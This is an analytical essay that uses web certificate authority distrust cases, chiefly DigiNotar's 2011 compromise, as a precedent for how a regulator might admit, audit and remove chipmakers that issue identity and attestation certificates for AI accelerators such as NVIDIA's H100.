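# Certificate authority distrust on the web as a precedent for policing the makers of AI chip identities

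## How certificates vouch for websites and for AI chips

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for websites by signing certificates, small files that bind a website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers use these certificates to distinguish a bank's real site from an impostor's. Browser makers choose which CAs to accept, and they distrust a CA when they stop accepting its certificates. Since 2011 they have distrusted several, including DigiNotar, Symantec and TrustCor.

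AI chips now carry certificates too. The chipmaker signs them, and a remote computer can use them to check that a chip is genuine and running approved firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device). Cloud customers use this check to protect their data. A regulator could use it to learn which chips a data centre holds and what state they are in, and would then depend on the chipmaker much as a browser depends on a certificate authority. The two systems use nearly the same cryptography and differ mostly in what an owner can replace when an issuer fails.

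### A web certificate, from root to website

Both systems rest on key pairs. A key pair is two large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder through a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain website or device. "Issuer" here means whoever signs identity certificates, whether a CA or a chipmaker.

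Take a bank whose site is at bank.example. Three certificates connect it to the visitor's browser:

- The root certificate holds the CA's topmost public key. The CA signed it with the matching private key, so the signature is circular and proves nothing. Its authority comes from the browser or operating system maker, who placed it in a root store, the list of accepted roots that ships with the software. (The rules and staff that decide who gets onto the list make up a root program.)
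- The intermediate certificate holds a second key of the CA, for everyday signing. The root key signs this certificate and then goes back into a vault. If a thief takes the intermediate key, the CA can cancel the intermediate and keep its root.
- The website's own certificate contains the name bank.example, the site's public key, and a start and end date. The intermediate key signs it. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the name, commonly by asking for a particular value to appear on the site or in its domain records.

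When a visitor opens the site, the bank's server sends its own certificate and the intermediate certificate. The browser checks that the name on the bank's certificate matches the site's address, that the current date is within the validity dates, and that each signature can be verified with the key one level up, until the chain reaches a root in the store. It also checks whether a certificate has been revoked, or cancelled before it expires, usually by using a list that the browser maker compiles and sends out. Most large browsers also require proof that the certificate appears in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Finally, the server has to sign part of the connection's opening exchange with its private key, because anyone can copy a certificate.

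None of this proves that the bank is honest. The signature checks also cannot detect a false certificate that a CA signed by mistake or while an intruder controlled its systems, because the signature is valid. Visitors therefore depend on the CA's conduct, which is why browser makers began policing it.

### The same chain inside an AI accelerator

NVIDIA's H100, which reached the market in late 2022, is one example. It is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the confidential-computing vendor Edgeless Systems, it was the first GPU with comprehensive features for confidential computing, which means using hardware to protect data from whoever operates the machine. Every H100 has its own private key, "burned into the fuses" at production. These fuses are tiny elements on the chip that the factory can write only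 once.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the H100's protections, gives the fullest account of the certificates above that key. It describes a chain of five certificates, compared with the bank's three. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by a certificate for the chip model and one for the "provisioner", the issuer that signs each GPU's device identity certificate. The device identity certificate states that a given public key belongs to a given genuine GPU.

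The fifth certificate, which has no counterpart on the web, is for the GPU's attestation key. When the GPU starts, it derives this key pair from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware (a measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured code changes). The identity key signs the certificate, and the attestation key signs the chip's reports.

NVIDIA runs its hierarchy under the name NVIDIA Device Identity Services, which NVIDIA describes as a public-key infrastructure (PKI) for its devices, that is, the whole apparatus of keys and certificates under a root. NVIDIA (2026) sets out the levels for one product, a switch tray that connects GPUs in a rack:

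| Level | What it is | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | NVIDIA's root CA for device identities | itself |
| L2 | an intermediate CA for this type of identity, held at NVIDIA's headquarters | L1 |
| L3 | the intermediate CAs for manufacturing facilities, which certify devices directly | L2 |
| L4 | the key in the individual device | L3 |

NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root, one L2 certificate and four L3 certificates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, for one switch tray. The H100's model and provisioner certificates fit the same pattern. The split between headquarters and factory sites is documented for the tray but only likely for the GPU. If the GPU does follow it, the keys that certify new chips are used close to the production line, where many people and machines handle the product.

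In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report about its identity and software for someone to check at a distance. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how this works for a GPU. The checking software, or verifier, fetches a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver software on the host machine. Because a tampered driver could supply its own root certificate, the verifier discards the root it receives and uses a copy it already holds, just as a browser uses the roots in its root store. It then checks the signatures up the chain and queries NVIDIA's status service for revoked certificates.

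Next, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate. It then reads the GPU's reported driver and firmware versions and downloads the reference values for those versions, which are NVIDIA's signed lists of the hashes that approved code should produce. If any record does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

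NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier's verdict covers. Besides the points above, the verifier checks that the certificate chain belongs to NVIDIA's PKI and has not expired. It also checks that the report contains the random number the verifier sent at the start, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verdict records whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off.

NVIDIA handles revocation with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a method from the web. A verifier sends a certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the possible answers as good, revoked and unknown. Its sample answer, for a certificate in the reference-value hierarchy, was produced on 11 September 2024 and due for renewal exactly one day later. If that interval is typical, a verifier that stores answers until they lapse could keep accepting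 a revoked certificate for up to a day.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a successful check shows that the device is "indeed an NVIDIA-manufactured Hopper GPU" (the H100's chip generation) running in its confidential mode. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the check doesn't show where the machine is, which would be important to a regulator looking for smuggled chips. The records describe the chip's firmware and configuration and don't log what it has computed.

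### Attester, endorser, verifier, relying party

Engineers have standard names for these parties, defined in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document is RFC 9334 from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. An attester provides evidence about itself, a verifier judges that evidence, and a relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence. A further party, again typically the manufacturer, supplies reference values. One organisation can hold several roles.

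| Role | On the web | For AI chips under a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | the website's server | the chip |
| Endorser | the CA | the chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | none | the chipmaker |
| Verifier | the browser | the regulator, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | the browser, for its user | the regulator |

The web column fits only loosely, because a website proves that it holds a key, not what software it runs. Still, the table shows how much more NVIDIA does than a CA, which vouches for other people's websites. NVIDIA vouches for its own product, wrote the firmware that the product reports on, and decides which versions count as good.

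Birkholz and colleagues define trust as a choice that one party makes about another, and trustworthiness as a quality of the other party that may inform that choice. In practice, the verifier records its choice in a store of "trust anchors", usually the endorsers' public keys, and accepts whatever chains back to them. A browser's version is the root store. A regulator's version would be an acceptance list, naming the chip issuers whose certificates it accepts. The regulator would distrust an issuer by removing it from the list or by refusing some class of its certificates.

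A verdict must also have consequences. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many attestation standards, warns that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs reports "in a place nobody checks". It needs privileges to grant or withhold. Browsers can refuse to load a page, and a regulator would need some equivalent, such as a licence condition, for its acceptance list to affect data centres.

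### Running the verifier oneself

A regulator wary of the chipmaker might want to verify chips itself. Intel sells an attestation service that covers NVIDIA's GPUs, Intel Trust Authority, which shows how independent such verification can be. By default, the service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and includes NVIDIA's verdict in its own (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is down, a customer who asked for a joint check of processor and GPU gets an error and no verdict. Intel also offers a local verifier that checks the evidence without calling NVIDIA's service, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and the certificate status.

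So the local verifier does the checking, but NVIDIA still supplies the data it checks against. A regulator could store some of this data in advance. The root certificate is a fixed file, and the reference values could be archived (in Intel's sample output, the certificates behind these values are valid until late 2027). Stored revocation responses can't replace new ones, because an old response doesn't show that a certificate is still valid. If a chipmaker stopped answering a regulator's queries, the regulator would soon have to either accept chips without knowing whether their certificates had been revoked or reject them all.

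NVIDIA also restricts use of its software by contract. Users without an enterprise licence may use it only to develop a confidential computing service, and anyone who offers it within a paid service needs a commercial licence first. A public regulator would need its own terms, which it would presumably get by agreement or by law.

A verifier can reduce its reliance on the chipmaker but not eliminate it. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a verifier that stores the keys of individual devices instead of the manufacturer's, which narrows its trust to those devices. A draft specification by the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open data-centre hardware, takes a similar approach. A data-centre operator checks a new device against the vendor's certificates once, on arrival, and then signs its own certificate for the device. If someone later steals the vendor's keys, devices already enrolled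 remain credible. Trust in the vendor becomes "point-in-time", in the draft's phrase, but the operator still needs it because the vendor's certificates are the main evidence at enrolment that the device is genuine. After enrolment, a verifier that could not examine firmware code itself would still need the vendor to identify approved firmware.

Support for customers' own certificates varies even among NVIDIA's products. The ConnectX-9 network adapter has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates for the external security chips in its switch systems (NVIDIA, 2026).

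### How a chip issuer can fail

A verifier takes several things from the chipmaker on faith, and each of them can be wrong while every signature checks out. There are at least five ways for this to happen:

- Someone steals a signing key. With the key of a factory-level issuer, a thief can certify keys made on a laptop, and the resulting chain ends at the chipmaker's real root. The damage grows with the level of the key, up to the root itself, which would discredit everything below it. This is the risk that leads the Open Compute Project to suggest operators' own certificates. A status service might catch the forgeries by answering "unknown" for serial numbers that the chipmaker never issued, but only if it keeps a complete record of what it did issue.
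- The chipmaker itself certifies a key that is in no genuine chip. A factory error could cause this, or a bribed employee, or an order from a government. Whoever holds the private key can then compose any report they like, in software, with no chip behind it. This is the nearest relative of a false certificate for a bank's website.
- The chipmaker certifies more identities than it makes chips. Here a real chip may stand behind every answer, yet the count is wrong. A GPU with two identities could answer once for itself and once for a GPU that has left the country. Extra certificates aren't suspicious in themselves, given that some devices have slots for them, so a regulator who counts chips would have to fix on one identity per chip.
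- The chipmaker approves bad firmware. If the reference values include a version that misreports the chip's state, the comparison comes out as a match and the verifier records a success. The chip's identity certificate remains entirely sound throughout. For its networking products, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a separate chain of three certificates for signing reference values, so a thief could also bring this about without touching the identity keys.
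- The chipmaker refuses or delays revocation. Suppose researchers show that attackers have extracted the key of a particular chip. Until the chipmaker acts, its status service goes on answering "good". It may hesitate for commercial reasons, since revocation can make a customer's expensive hardware useless for confidential work. Haste has costs too: the Trusted Computing Group notes that a single bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn machines worth millions.

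Attestation alone will not expose most of these, because a verifier cannot tell a certificate for a key on a laptop from one for a key inside a chip. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a factory audit, a public record of certificates, or a physical inspection that finds fewer chips than were reported.

### What a failed issuer leaves behind

A website can replace its certificate in minutes. Its server generates a new key pair, proves to a CA that it controls the domain name, and installs the certificate the CA issues. On much of the web, software does all of this automatically. Sites already replace their certificates regularly because web certificates expire within months.

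A chip gets its identity when it is manufactured. Its private key is in the fuses, and the owner can't replace it. In Intel's published sample output, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, the date the certificate standard reserves for "no expiry". If the device and the verifier support it, the chipmaker or an operator can sign a new certificate for the same key. That helps if the problem was with the issuer's key, but not if the chip's own key has leaked.

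Websites also have more possible issuers than chips do. Browsers accept dozens of CAs, nearly all of which can certify any name on the web, so a bank that loses its CA can get a certificate from a competing CA the same day. But an intruder in any accepted CA, even one the bank has never used, can produce a false certificate for the bank. Chips avoid this weakness if the verifier ties each root to one maker, since a failure at AMD would then not let anyone counterfeit an NVIDIA GPU. But only NVIDIA knows first-hand which keys it put into its chips, so if a regulator removes NVIDIA from its list, the owners of those chips cannot turn to another maker for certificates.

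## Admitting and auditing certificate issuers

A CA that wants browsers to accept its certificates needs approval from each root program separately. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run the most important ones. CAs file their certificates, policies and audit reports in a shared register, the Common CA Database (CCADB). Its common policy, CCADB (2026), lets each program set stricter rules.

### Getting into a root store

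Google Chrome's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) sets out seven steps. The CA gets access to the database, enters its root certificate with the supporting documents, and submits a request. Google's staff check that the file is complete and meets the minimum requirements. After a public discussion, Google reviews the file in detail, along with anything raised in the discussion, and then tells the CA its decision.

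The main document in the file is the CA's published policy, usually called a certification practice statement, which describes how the CA checks applicants, guards its keys and revokes certificates. From July 2027 Mozilla will require these commitments to be explicit and verifiable, so a CA may not write "promptly" or "periodically" where it could give a number.

The applicant also needs evidence of its key ceremony, the scripted procedure in which staff generate the root key while an outside auditor watches. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), the CA must have generated the key no more than five years before applying and undergone at least one complete audit, preferably covering 180 days or more. Mozilla has the same five-year limit and wants an unbroken audit record from the day of the ceremony.

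A CA can meet all of these requirements and still be rejected. Google accepts a root only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Google judges that value mainly by whether the CA is actively issuing website certificates, how many of them appear on the internet, and how often Chrome relies on them. Almost any accepted CA can certify any website, so a CA with few customers puts every user at risk if its key is stolen, while helping very few of them. Google therefore rejects CAs that don't offer a broad service, however well they are run. Mozilla bases its decision on the risk to typical users and asks that the CA provide some service relevant to them.

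Neither company has to explain a refusal. Mozilla does allow an appeal to a Firefox leadership committee.

Getting a root into the major stores usually takes two to three years, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. In March 2026, Ben Wilson of Mozilla's root program reported 30 requests in the queue, of which 25 were still at the stage of supplying or verifying information and one was in public discussion (Wilson 2026, *Mozilla News*).

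### Rules and incident reports after admission

Once admitted, a CA must follow the Baseline Requirements, the rulebook of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on standards. The rules cover how a CA confirms that an applicant controls a domain, how it protects its keys, and how fast it revokes bad certificates. The deadline for revocation is 24 hours for the most serious problems and five days for most others. No single member can grant an exemption, and Google says this applies to it too.

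The root programs add their own conditions. Google will limit each CA to two roots from September 2027 and removes any root whose key is more than 15 years old. Where the law permits, a CA must notify Google at least 30 days before a sale or change of control. The CA may not assume that its place in the root store will transfer to the buyer.

Any breach of these rules counts as an incident, even if nobody was harmed. The CA has to report it publicly on Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, which Google also uses. The report includes a timeline, a root cause, the affected certificates and a list of remedies with dates. Outsiders can post questions for the CA below the report. If the CA misses a required deadline, such as one for revoking certificates, it has to file a second report on the missed deadline.

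A 2026 case shows how strictly Google applies the rules. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required every issuing certificate below a root in its store to be dedicated to website connections. On 10 July, it told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that six certificates broke this rule. The company's report, *Firmaprofesional* (2026), added a seventh that Google had not listed. The certificates served other purposes, such as timestamps and smart-card logins, and none had ever signed a certificate for a website.

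The company had twice confirmed to Google, in March 2025 and February 2026, that it had read the policy and intended to comply, and it had not answered three other messages from Google. It planned to move its services to newer roots but had never tied the plan to Google's deadline.

Google set a distrust-after date of 30 September 2026. Chrome would accept certificates logged by that date until they expired and reject any logged later. Firmaprofesional did not contest the decision. By early September it was issuing all its public website certificates through DigiCert, a larger CA, and 948 of its own certificates had not yet expired. It planned to ask browsers to remove the root from 19 October.

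So a CA lost its place in Chrome for breaking a rule about the contents of a few certificates, even though it had issued no false certificate and harmed no one. Google could find the fault without an auditor because CAs have to disclose their issuing certificates and anyone can read the relevant field. Root programs depend on auditors to check what happens inside a CA's offices and data centres, which is much harder to police.

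### What the auditors had certified

Root programs accept two kinds of audit. One, WebTrust, comes from the accounting profession, and CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, keeps the list of approved practitioners. The other follows standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In both, the CA hires and pays an outside firm, which gives an opinion on whether the CA's controls met the criteria over a period of up to a year.

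PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar, the Dutch CA that an intruder broke into in 2011, against ETSI TS 101 456, a standard for CAs that issue "qualified" certificates, the kind behind legally recognised electronic signatures. An early version of Mozilla's policy listed that standard among those it accepted. After the break-in, the security firm Fox-IT examined DigiNotar's network and found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it investigated. The servers that issued certificates all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. A competent tester could have found most of this in days, but the certification evidently did not require such a test.

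At Symantec, the problem was the scope of an audit. Symantec let a South Korean partner, CrossCert, check applicants and have certificates issued from Symantec's own CAs. Ernst & Young's Korean firm did a WebTrust audit of CrossCert, but it left out some of the issuing CAs that CrossCert could use, which it should have covered. The auditor gave conflicting explanations, one of which was the budget. Anyone who had compared the auditor's list of CAs with Symantec's would have noticed the omission.

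TrustCor's audits are the hardest to fault. The company had passed its WebTrust audits, and browser makers had no evidence that it had issued false certificates when they distrusted it in 2022. They were concerned about its ties to a company that had distributed data-collecting code in phone apps. WebTrust auditors examine how a CA handles keys and certificates, not its owners' other businesses. A better auditor working to the same criteria would probably have reached the same opinion.

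### Why a yearly audit misses such faults

Auditors work from samples, as do CAs when they check their own certificates. The Baseline Requirements tell a CA to check at least 3% of its new certificates every quarter. If *k* certificates are false and a random sample covers a share *f* of all certificates, the chance that the sample includes at least one false certificate is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With a 3% sample, the chance is 3% if one certificate is false, 26% if ten are and 95% if a hundred are.

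Sampling is therefore good at finding a sloppy routine that spoils hundreds of certificates, but it will probably miss a single certificate issued to a spy. Even these odds assume that the false certificates are in the records the auditor samples. An intruder who controls the issuing system may be able to keep them out of those records, in which case a larger sample would not help.

Audits can also be slow to reveal faults. The audit period lasts up to a year, and the report normally follows within three months of its end, so a root program may not learn of a fault from the first day of the period until 15 months later. The intruder at DigiNotar issued fraudulent certificates within weeks of breaking in.

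The CA also defines the scope of its own audit by telling the auditor which systems, sites and issuing certificates exist. The auditor's fee depends partly on how many of them are in scope, and neither side gains from making the list longer. An auditor can test everything on the list and report honestly, but a reader who never sees the full list will overestimate what the audit covered.

### What root programs changed

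Audit rules have tightened step by step since DigiNotar. According to Mozilla's history of the rules, the Baseline Requirements made auditor-witnessed key ceremonies compulsory for all website CAs in July 2012. Mozilla began requiring audits against the Baseline Requirements in January 2013, and since June 2017 it has required audits to cover a key continuously from its creation.

Other changes deal with scope. A CA in Mozilla's program must enter every new issuing certificate in the shared database within seven days of creating it and before the certificate signs anything. The certificate must then appear in the next audit report. Mozilla can therefore compare its own list with the auditor's, which would have exposed the gap at CrossCert. The report must also list which of the CA's locations the auditor examined and which it did not. The Baseline Requirements now forbid CAs from delegating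 the check of domain control to an outside partner, as Symantec had done.

Mozilla can also refuse an auditor who meets all the formal criteria, or order a second audit from a different firm at the CA's expense. Audit reports must name the lead auditor and give the team's qualifications. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had audited the Chinese CA WoSign, another CA that browsers distrusted.

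Mozilla complains in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that ordinary audit reports give little insight into the controls and tests behind the auditor's opinion. Under the newest change, website CAs will also have to obtain a Detailed Controls Report for audit periods that start in July 2027 or later. In it, the auditor describes the boundaries of the CA's systems, each control, how it was tested, the result, and what the tests left out.

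These reports won't be public, because they could help an attacker. Mozilla can require a CA to provide one within 30 days. A CA may not sign a contract with its auditor that would prevent this, so it can't cite such a contract as a reason to refuse.

In the discussion of the draft that Wilson (2026) opened in *MRSP 3.1*, Aaron Gable feared that the reform could raise audit costs substantially, though he expected more detailed audits to benefit the whole industry. If the CrossCert audit really did leave out some CAs because of budget, more demanding audits will also give CAs and auditors more reason to economise. The other rules, on disclosure and scope, limit how far they can do so unnoticed.

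None of this would let an auditor detect an intrusion as it happens or find a certificate that is missing from the CA's records. Browser makers rely on public logs for that.

### What chipmakers publish about their own issuers

Much less information is public for chips. NVIDIA publishes its root and intermediate certificates with their fingerprints. Its list of platform certificates doesn't include when the keys were generated, any witness to their generation, or any auditor. The switch-tray documentation doesn't specify who may use the signing keys or under what controls.

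NVIDIA seems to be adding to this. By June 2026 its device-identity site had entries for certificate policies and for reporting issues. An older menu of the same site, NVIDIA (2023), still online in March 2026, listed a page for reporting a compromise but none for policies. The company also has a general channel for reporting vulnerabilities in any of its products. A reporting channel is useful to a researcher who has extracted a key, but it doesn't oblige NVIDIA to publish what it learns, which a CA would have to do.

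NVIDIA does have outside auditors for other purposes. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* cites several ISO standards and SOC 2, an annual third-party audit of a company's security controls. The company that commissions a SOC 2 audit chooses which systems it covers. Unless NVIDIA included the identity CA and the factory systems, a regulator could learn nothing about them from the report. The CrossCert audit is a reason to check whether they were included.

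Intel and AMD run comparable certificate hierarchies for the confidential-computing features of their server processors. Both publish specifications for their certificate formats and for the services that distribute the certificates, which engineers need to build a verifier. A regulator would instead need documents showing who guards the signing keys, who witnessed their creation and who inspects the factories, and would have to ask both companies for them.

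It is reasonable to require a device issuer to publish a policy, since issuers in other industries already do. Cisco (2024), which makes network equipment, publishes a certificate policy for its internal root CA. In Britain's smart-meter system, Smart Energy Code Company's *Device Certificate Policy* includes a procedure for approving the issuer's practice statement, so the issuer does not set its terms alone.

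The closest model for an acceptance list may be the one used for smart-home devices. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry body behind the Matter standard for these devices, keeps a public ledger of the root certificates accepted for verifying Matter products. The alliance's *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024) sets common rules for the issuers. Smugglers have little interest in smart-home devices, so the scheme hasn't faced the pressure that AI chips would bring. Still, competing manufacturers have accepted a shared policy for the certificates they put in their own hardware.

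### Conditions for an acceptance list

A regulator could take over many of the web's conditions with small changes.

| Condition on the web | Version for a chip issuer |
|---|---|
| The CA publishes a policy with measurable commitments | The chipmaker also states how many identities a chip may have and how soon it revokes a leaked one |
| An auditor witnesses the root key ceremony | An auditor also witnesses the creation of factory-level keys |
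| Audits run without gaps while browsers accept the root | Audits run without gaps while the regulator accepts any chip under the root |
| The CA discloses each new issuing certificate before using it | The chipmaker discloses each factory-level issuer before it certifies a chip |
| The CA reports every incident publicly | The chipmaker reports every incident to the regulator, and publicly once the details no longer help a thief |
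| The CA gives notice before a change of control | The chipmaker also gives notice before a new contractor handles keys |
| The browser maker can obtain the auditor's detailed report and refuse the auditor | The regulator has the same rights |

The rule that Firmaprofesional broke would also be useful for chip identities. The company could not quickly revoke the offending certificates because other services depended on them. If a chipmaker kept separate issuers for GPUs and network equipment, a regulator could act against one without disabling the other. NVIDIA already has a separate intermediate for its switch-tray identities.

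Google's 15-year limit on root keys would need more care if applied to chips, because installed chips can't replace their identities. A regulator could instead set a last date for certifying new chips under an old root and accept chips already certified under it until they go out of service.

The test of value against risk does not transfer well to AI chipmakers. Google can turn down a small CA because websites have dozens of others to choose from. A regulator that applied the test to NVIDIA would find enormous value, since so much AI computing runs on its chips, and would approve the company almost regardless of the risk. The test could still keep out a minor chipmaker that handles keys carelessly, but for a dominant one the regulator would have to rely on fixed minimum conditions.

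Some of those conditions have no precedent on the web, mainly because outsiders can't repeat a chipmaker's check of its chips the way they can repeat a CA's check of who controls a domain name. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026) describes a scheme Google is considering, in which the proof of domain control would stay public so that anyone could verify it later. The claim that a private key exists only inside one GPU depends on what happened in a factory, perhaps in a few seconds, and leaves no comparable public record.

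Inspectors would therefore have to visit the site where keys enter the chips. They would first check whether each chip generates its own secret or a machine on the production line generates it and writes it into the chip's fuses. In the second design, the machine holds a copy at least briefly, so inspectors would have to establish that it can't keep or send one. They would also check that the factory's issuer signs only for keys from the production line, and find out who can override this. Some visits should be unannounced, since a factory can prepare for a scheduled yearly visit. The site may belong to a contractor in another country, so the chipmaker would have to secure access for inspectors in its manufacturing contracts before it applied.

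The regulator would also need to compare the number of certified identities with the number of chips. Suppose a factory certifies 1,000,000 identities and ships 970,000 working GPUs. The remaining 30,000 certificates should belong to chips in stock or to chips that failed a later test, and the factory should have destroyed the failed chips and revoked their certificates. If 500 certificates match no chip, then 500 private keys may be outside the factory's control, and anyone who holds one could use it to impersonate a GPU.

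By the same formula, inspectors who traced a random 0.5% of the certificates would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of those 500. If there were only ten, the chance would fall to 5%. Reconciling all of the factory's records is therefore more useful than tracing a sample, and the sample serves to test whether the records have been falsified. Inspectors have to trace each sampled certificate to a physical chip, not to a remote attestation.

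Firmware needs its own review, and web audits offer no model for one because a CA doesn't control the software on its customers' servers. A regulator would want an independent laboratory to examine the firmware that the chipmaker approves, or at least the parts that measure and report the chip's state. Auditors would have to check the keys that sign reference values as strictly as those that sign identities.

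A chipmaker will resist much of this, but it is least able to do so before a new model goes on sale. The H100's certificate chain includes a certificate for the chip model, so a regulator could admit models one at a time, before any data centre has bought them, and make inspection of the production line a condition for each. Once a million chips are running, refusing to admit the model would hurt their owners as much as the chipmaker.

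## Removing a compromised issuer at once: DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries and sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its network. By late September browser makers had stopped accepting its certificates and the company was bankrupt. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the firm that investigated the break-in for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry.

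### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar's CA servers stood in a room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN. Nobody could reach the servers directly from the internet, so the intruder went through other machines. On 17 June, the intruder used known flaws in outdated software to take over two public web servers. The intruder then entered a database server on the office network, probably with a password stored in a file on one of the web servers. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, though Fox-IT never established how.

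The intruder took longer to sign a certificate, first trying on 2 July and succeeding on 10 July with one for Google's sites. By midnight there were 283 false certificates. The intruder made 124 more on 18 July, and another 124 appeared on 20 July, which DigiNotar said duplicated the previous batch. In total, Fox-IT could identify 531 false certificates. They bore names such as Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, and 187 imitated the names of other CAs' roots.

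DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when a daily automatic test found certificates that its servers had issued but its back office had no record of. The test had been out of order until that day. If it had been running on 10 July, it might have revealed the intrusion nine days earlier. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed that it had contained the intrusion. It did not tell its customers or the government. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, argued in *Operation Black Tulip* that immediate reporting and a swift response would have limited the damage considerably.

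### How a check in Chrome exposed the attack

DigiNotar had missed one of the Google certificates. From 4 August, somebody used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The attacker first had to divert their traffic, most likely by planting false entries in name servers, which translate site names into network addresses. The victims' browsers then connected to an impostor server, which sent the false certificate. The certificate's signature was valid, and its chain ended at an accepted root. Many browsers also checked the certificate with DigiNotar's status service, which had no record of it and returned "good", the standard reply for an unknown serial number.

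Fox-IT could estimate the scale of the attack from these queries. Up to 29 August, the service gave that answer 654,313 times to 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the remaining addresses that Fox-IT sampled were proxies or similar relays, which people in Iran could have been using. The number of victims is much less certain, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent such queries.

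Chrome had an extra safeguard called certificate pinning, meaning that its code specified which certificates to accept for Google's own sites. It therefore rejected the false certificate even though the chain was valid. On 28 August a user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. The next day, 41 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar.

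Pinning protected Google's sites, but an attack on most other sites would have triggered no such warning. Browsers had also sent DigiNotar queries about several serial numbers for which Fox-IT never found a certificate, including 231 queries about one number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought these queries might have come from smaller attacks or from the attacker's own tests.

### Why no certificate was safe to keep

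When DigiNotar tried to revoke the Google certificate, its staff could not find it in the CA software. They had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that. Fox-IT later recovered the serial number from a deleted database file. Since one false certificate was missing from the records, others could be missing too.

Fox-IT could not determine from the logs how many false certificates the intruder had issued, because DigiNotar kept the logs on its eight CA servers and the intruder had administrator rights on all of them. The logs contained entries for the 531 known false certificates, but Fox-IT obtained only 333 of the certificates. It had no serial numbers for the other 198, which DigiNotar would have needed to revoke them. Fox-IT had recognised the 531 by their conspicuous names, so it could have missed a false certificate for an ordinary Dutch firm. Hoogstraaten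 and colleagues describe how an intruder might have left no trace by backing up the database and logs, signing some certificates, and then restoring the backup.

Fox-IT also compared the serial numbers in the servers' databases with the certificates on file. On four of the eight servers, it found 236 numbers in total that matched no certificate. Software faults could explain some of them, but Fox-IT knew that others belonged to false certificates.

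DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the keys. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. This might still have limited the damage, because the intruder could misuse only the keys that were active during the break-in. DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had inserted the cards. Switching off the module erased its internal log, and DigiNotar had not followed the vendor's advice to store that log on a separate server. But the servers' logs showed that many keys had been signing revocation lists automatically, so those keys must have been active.

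Fox-IT cleared only the certificates for card payments in shops. It relied on DigiNotar's statement that the smartcard for their issuer had been in a vault throughout.

Even the certificates DigiNotar had signed before the intruder arrived may not have been safe to trust. The CA software may have been able to produce a copy of an old certificate with the same serial number and dates but a different public key. If so, nobody could have told from the certificate alone which of the two was genuine, and a distrust-after date would not have helped because the intruder could choose the dates.

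On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar tried a narrower remedy from 1 September by having its certificate status service return "revoked" for every serial number missing from its back-office records. This protected only people whose browsers queried the service and acted on the response. ENISA noted that many browsers did neither, and that an attacker could block or fake the queries. A forged certificate that reused a serial number from the records would also have passed, since the query contained only the number. Browser makers therefore had to remove the issuer itself.

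### The price for browser makers

Removing DigiNotar caused very little disruption to the web as a whole. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher who collected the published facts on a cryptography mailing list, counted about 700 public web certificates from DigiNotar. Of the million most visited websites, 29 used one, all in the Netherlands. The known false certificates were nearly as numerous as the genuine ones.

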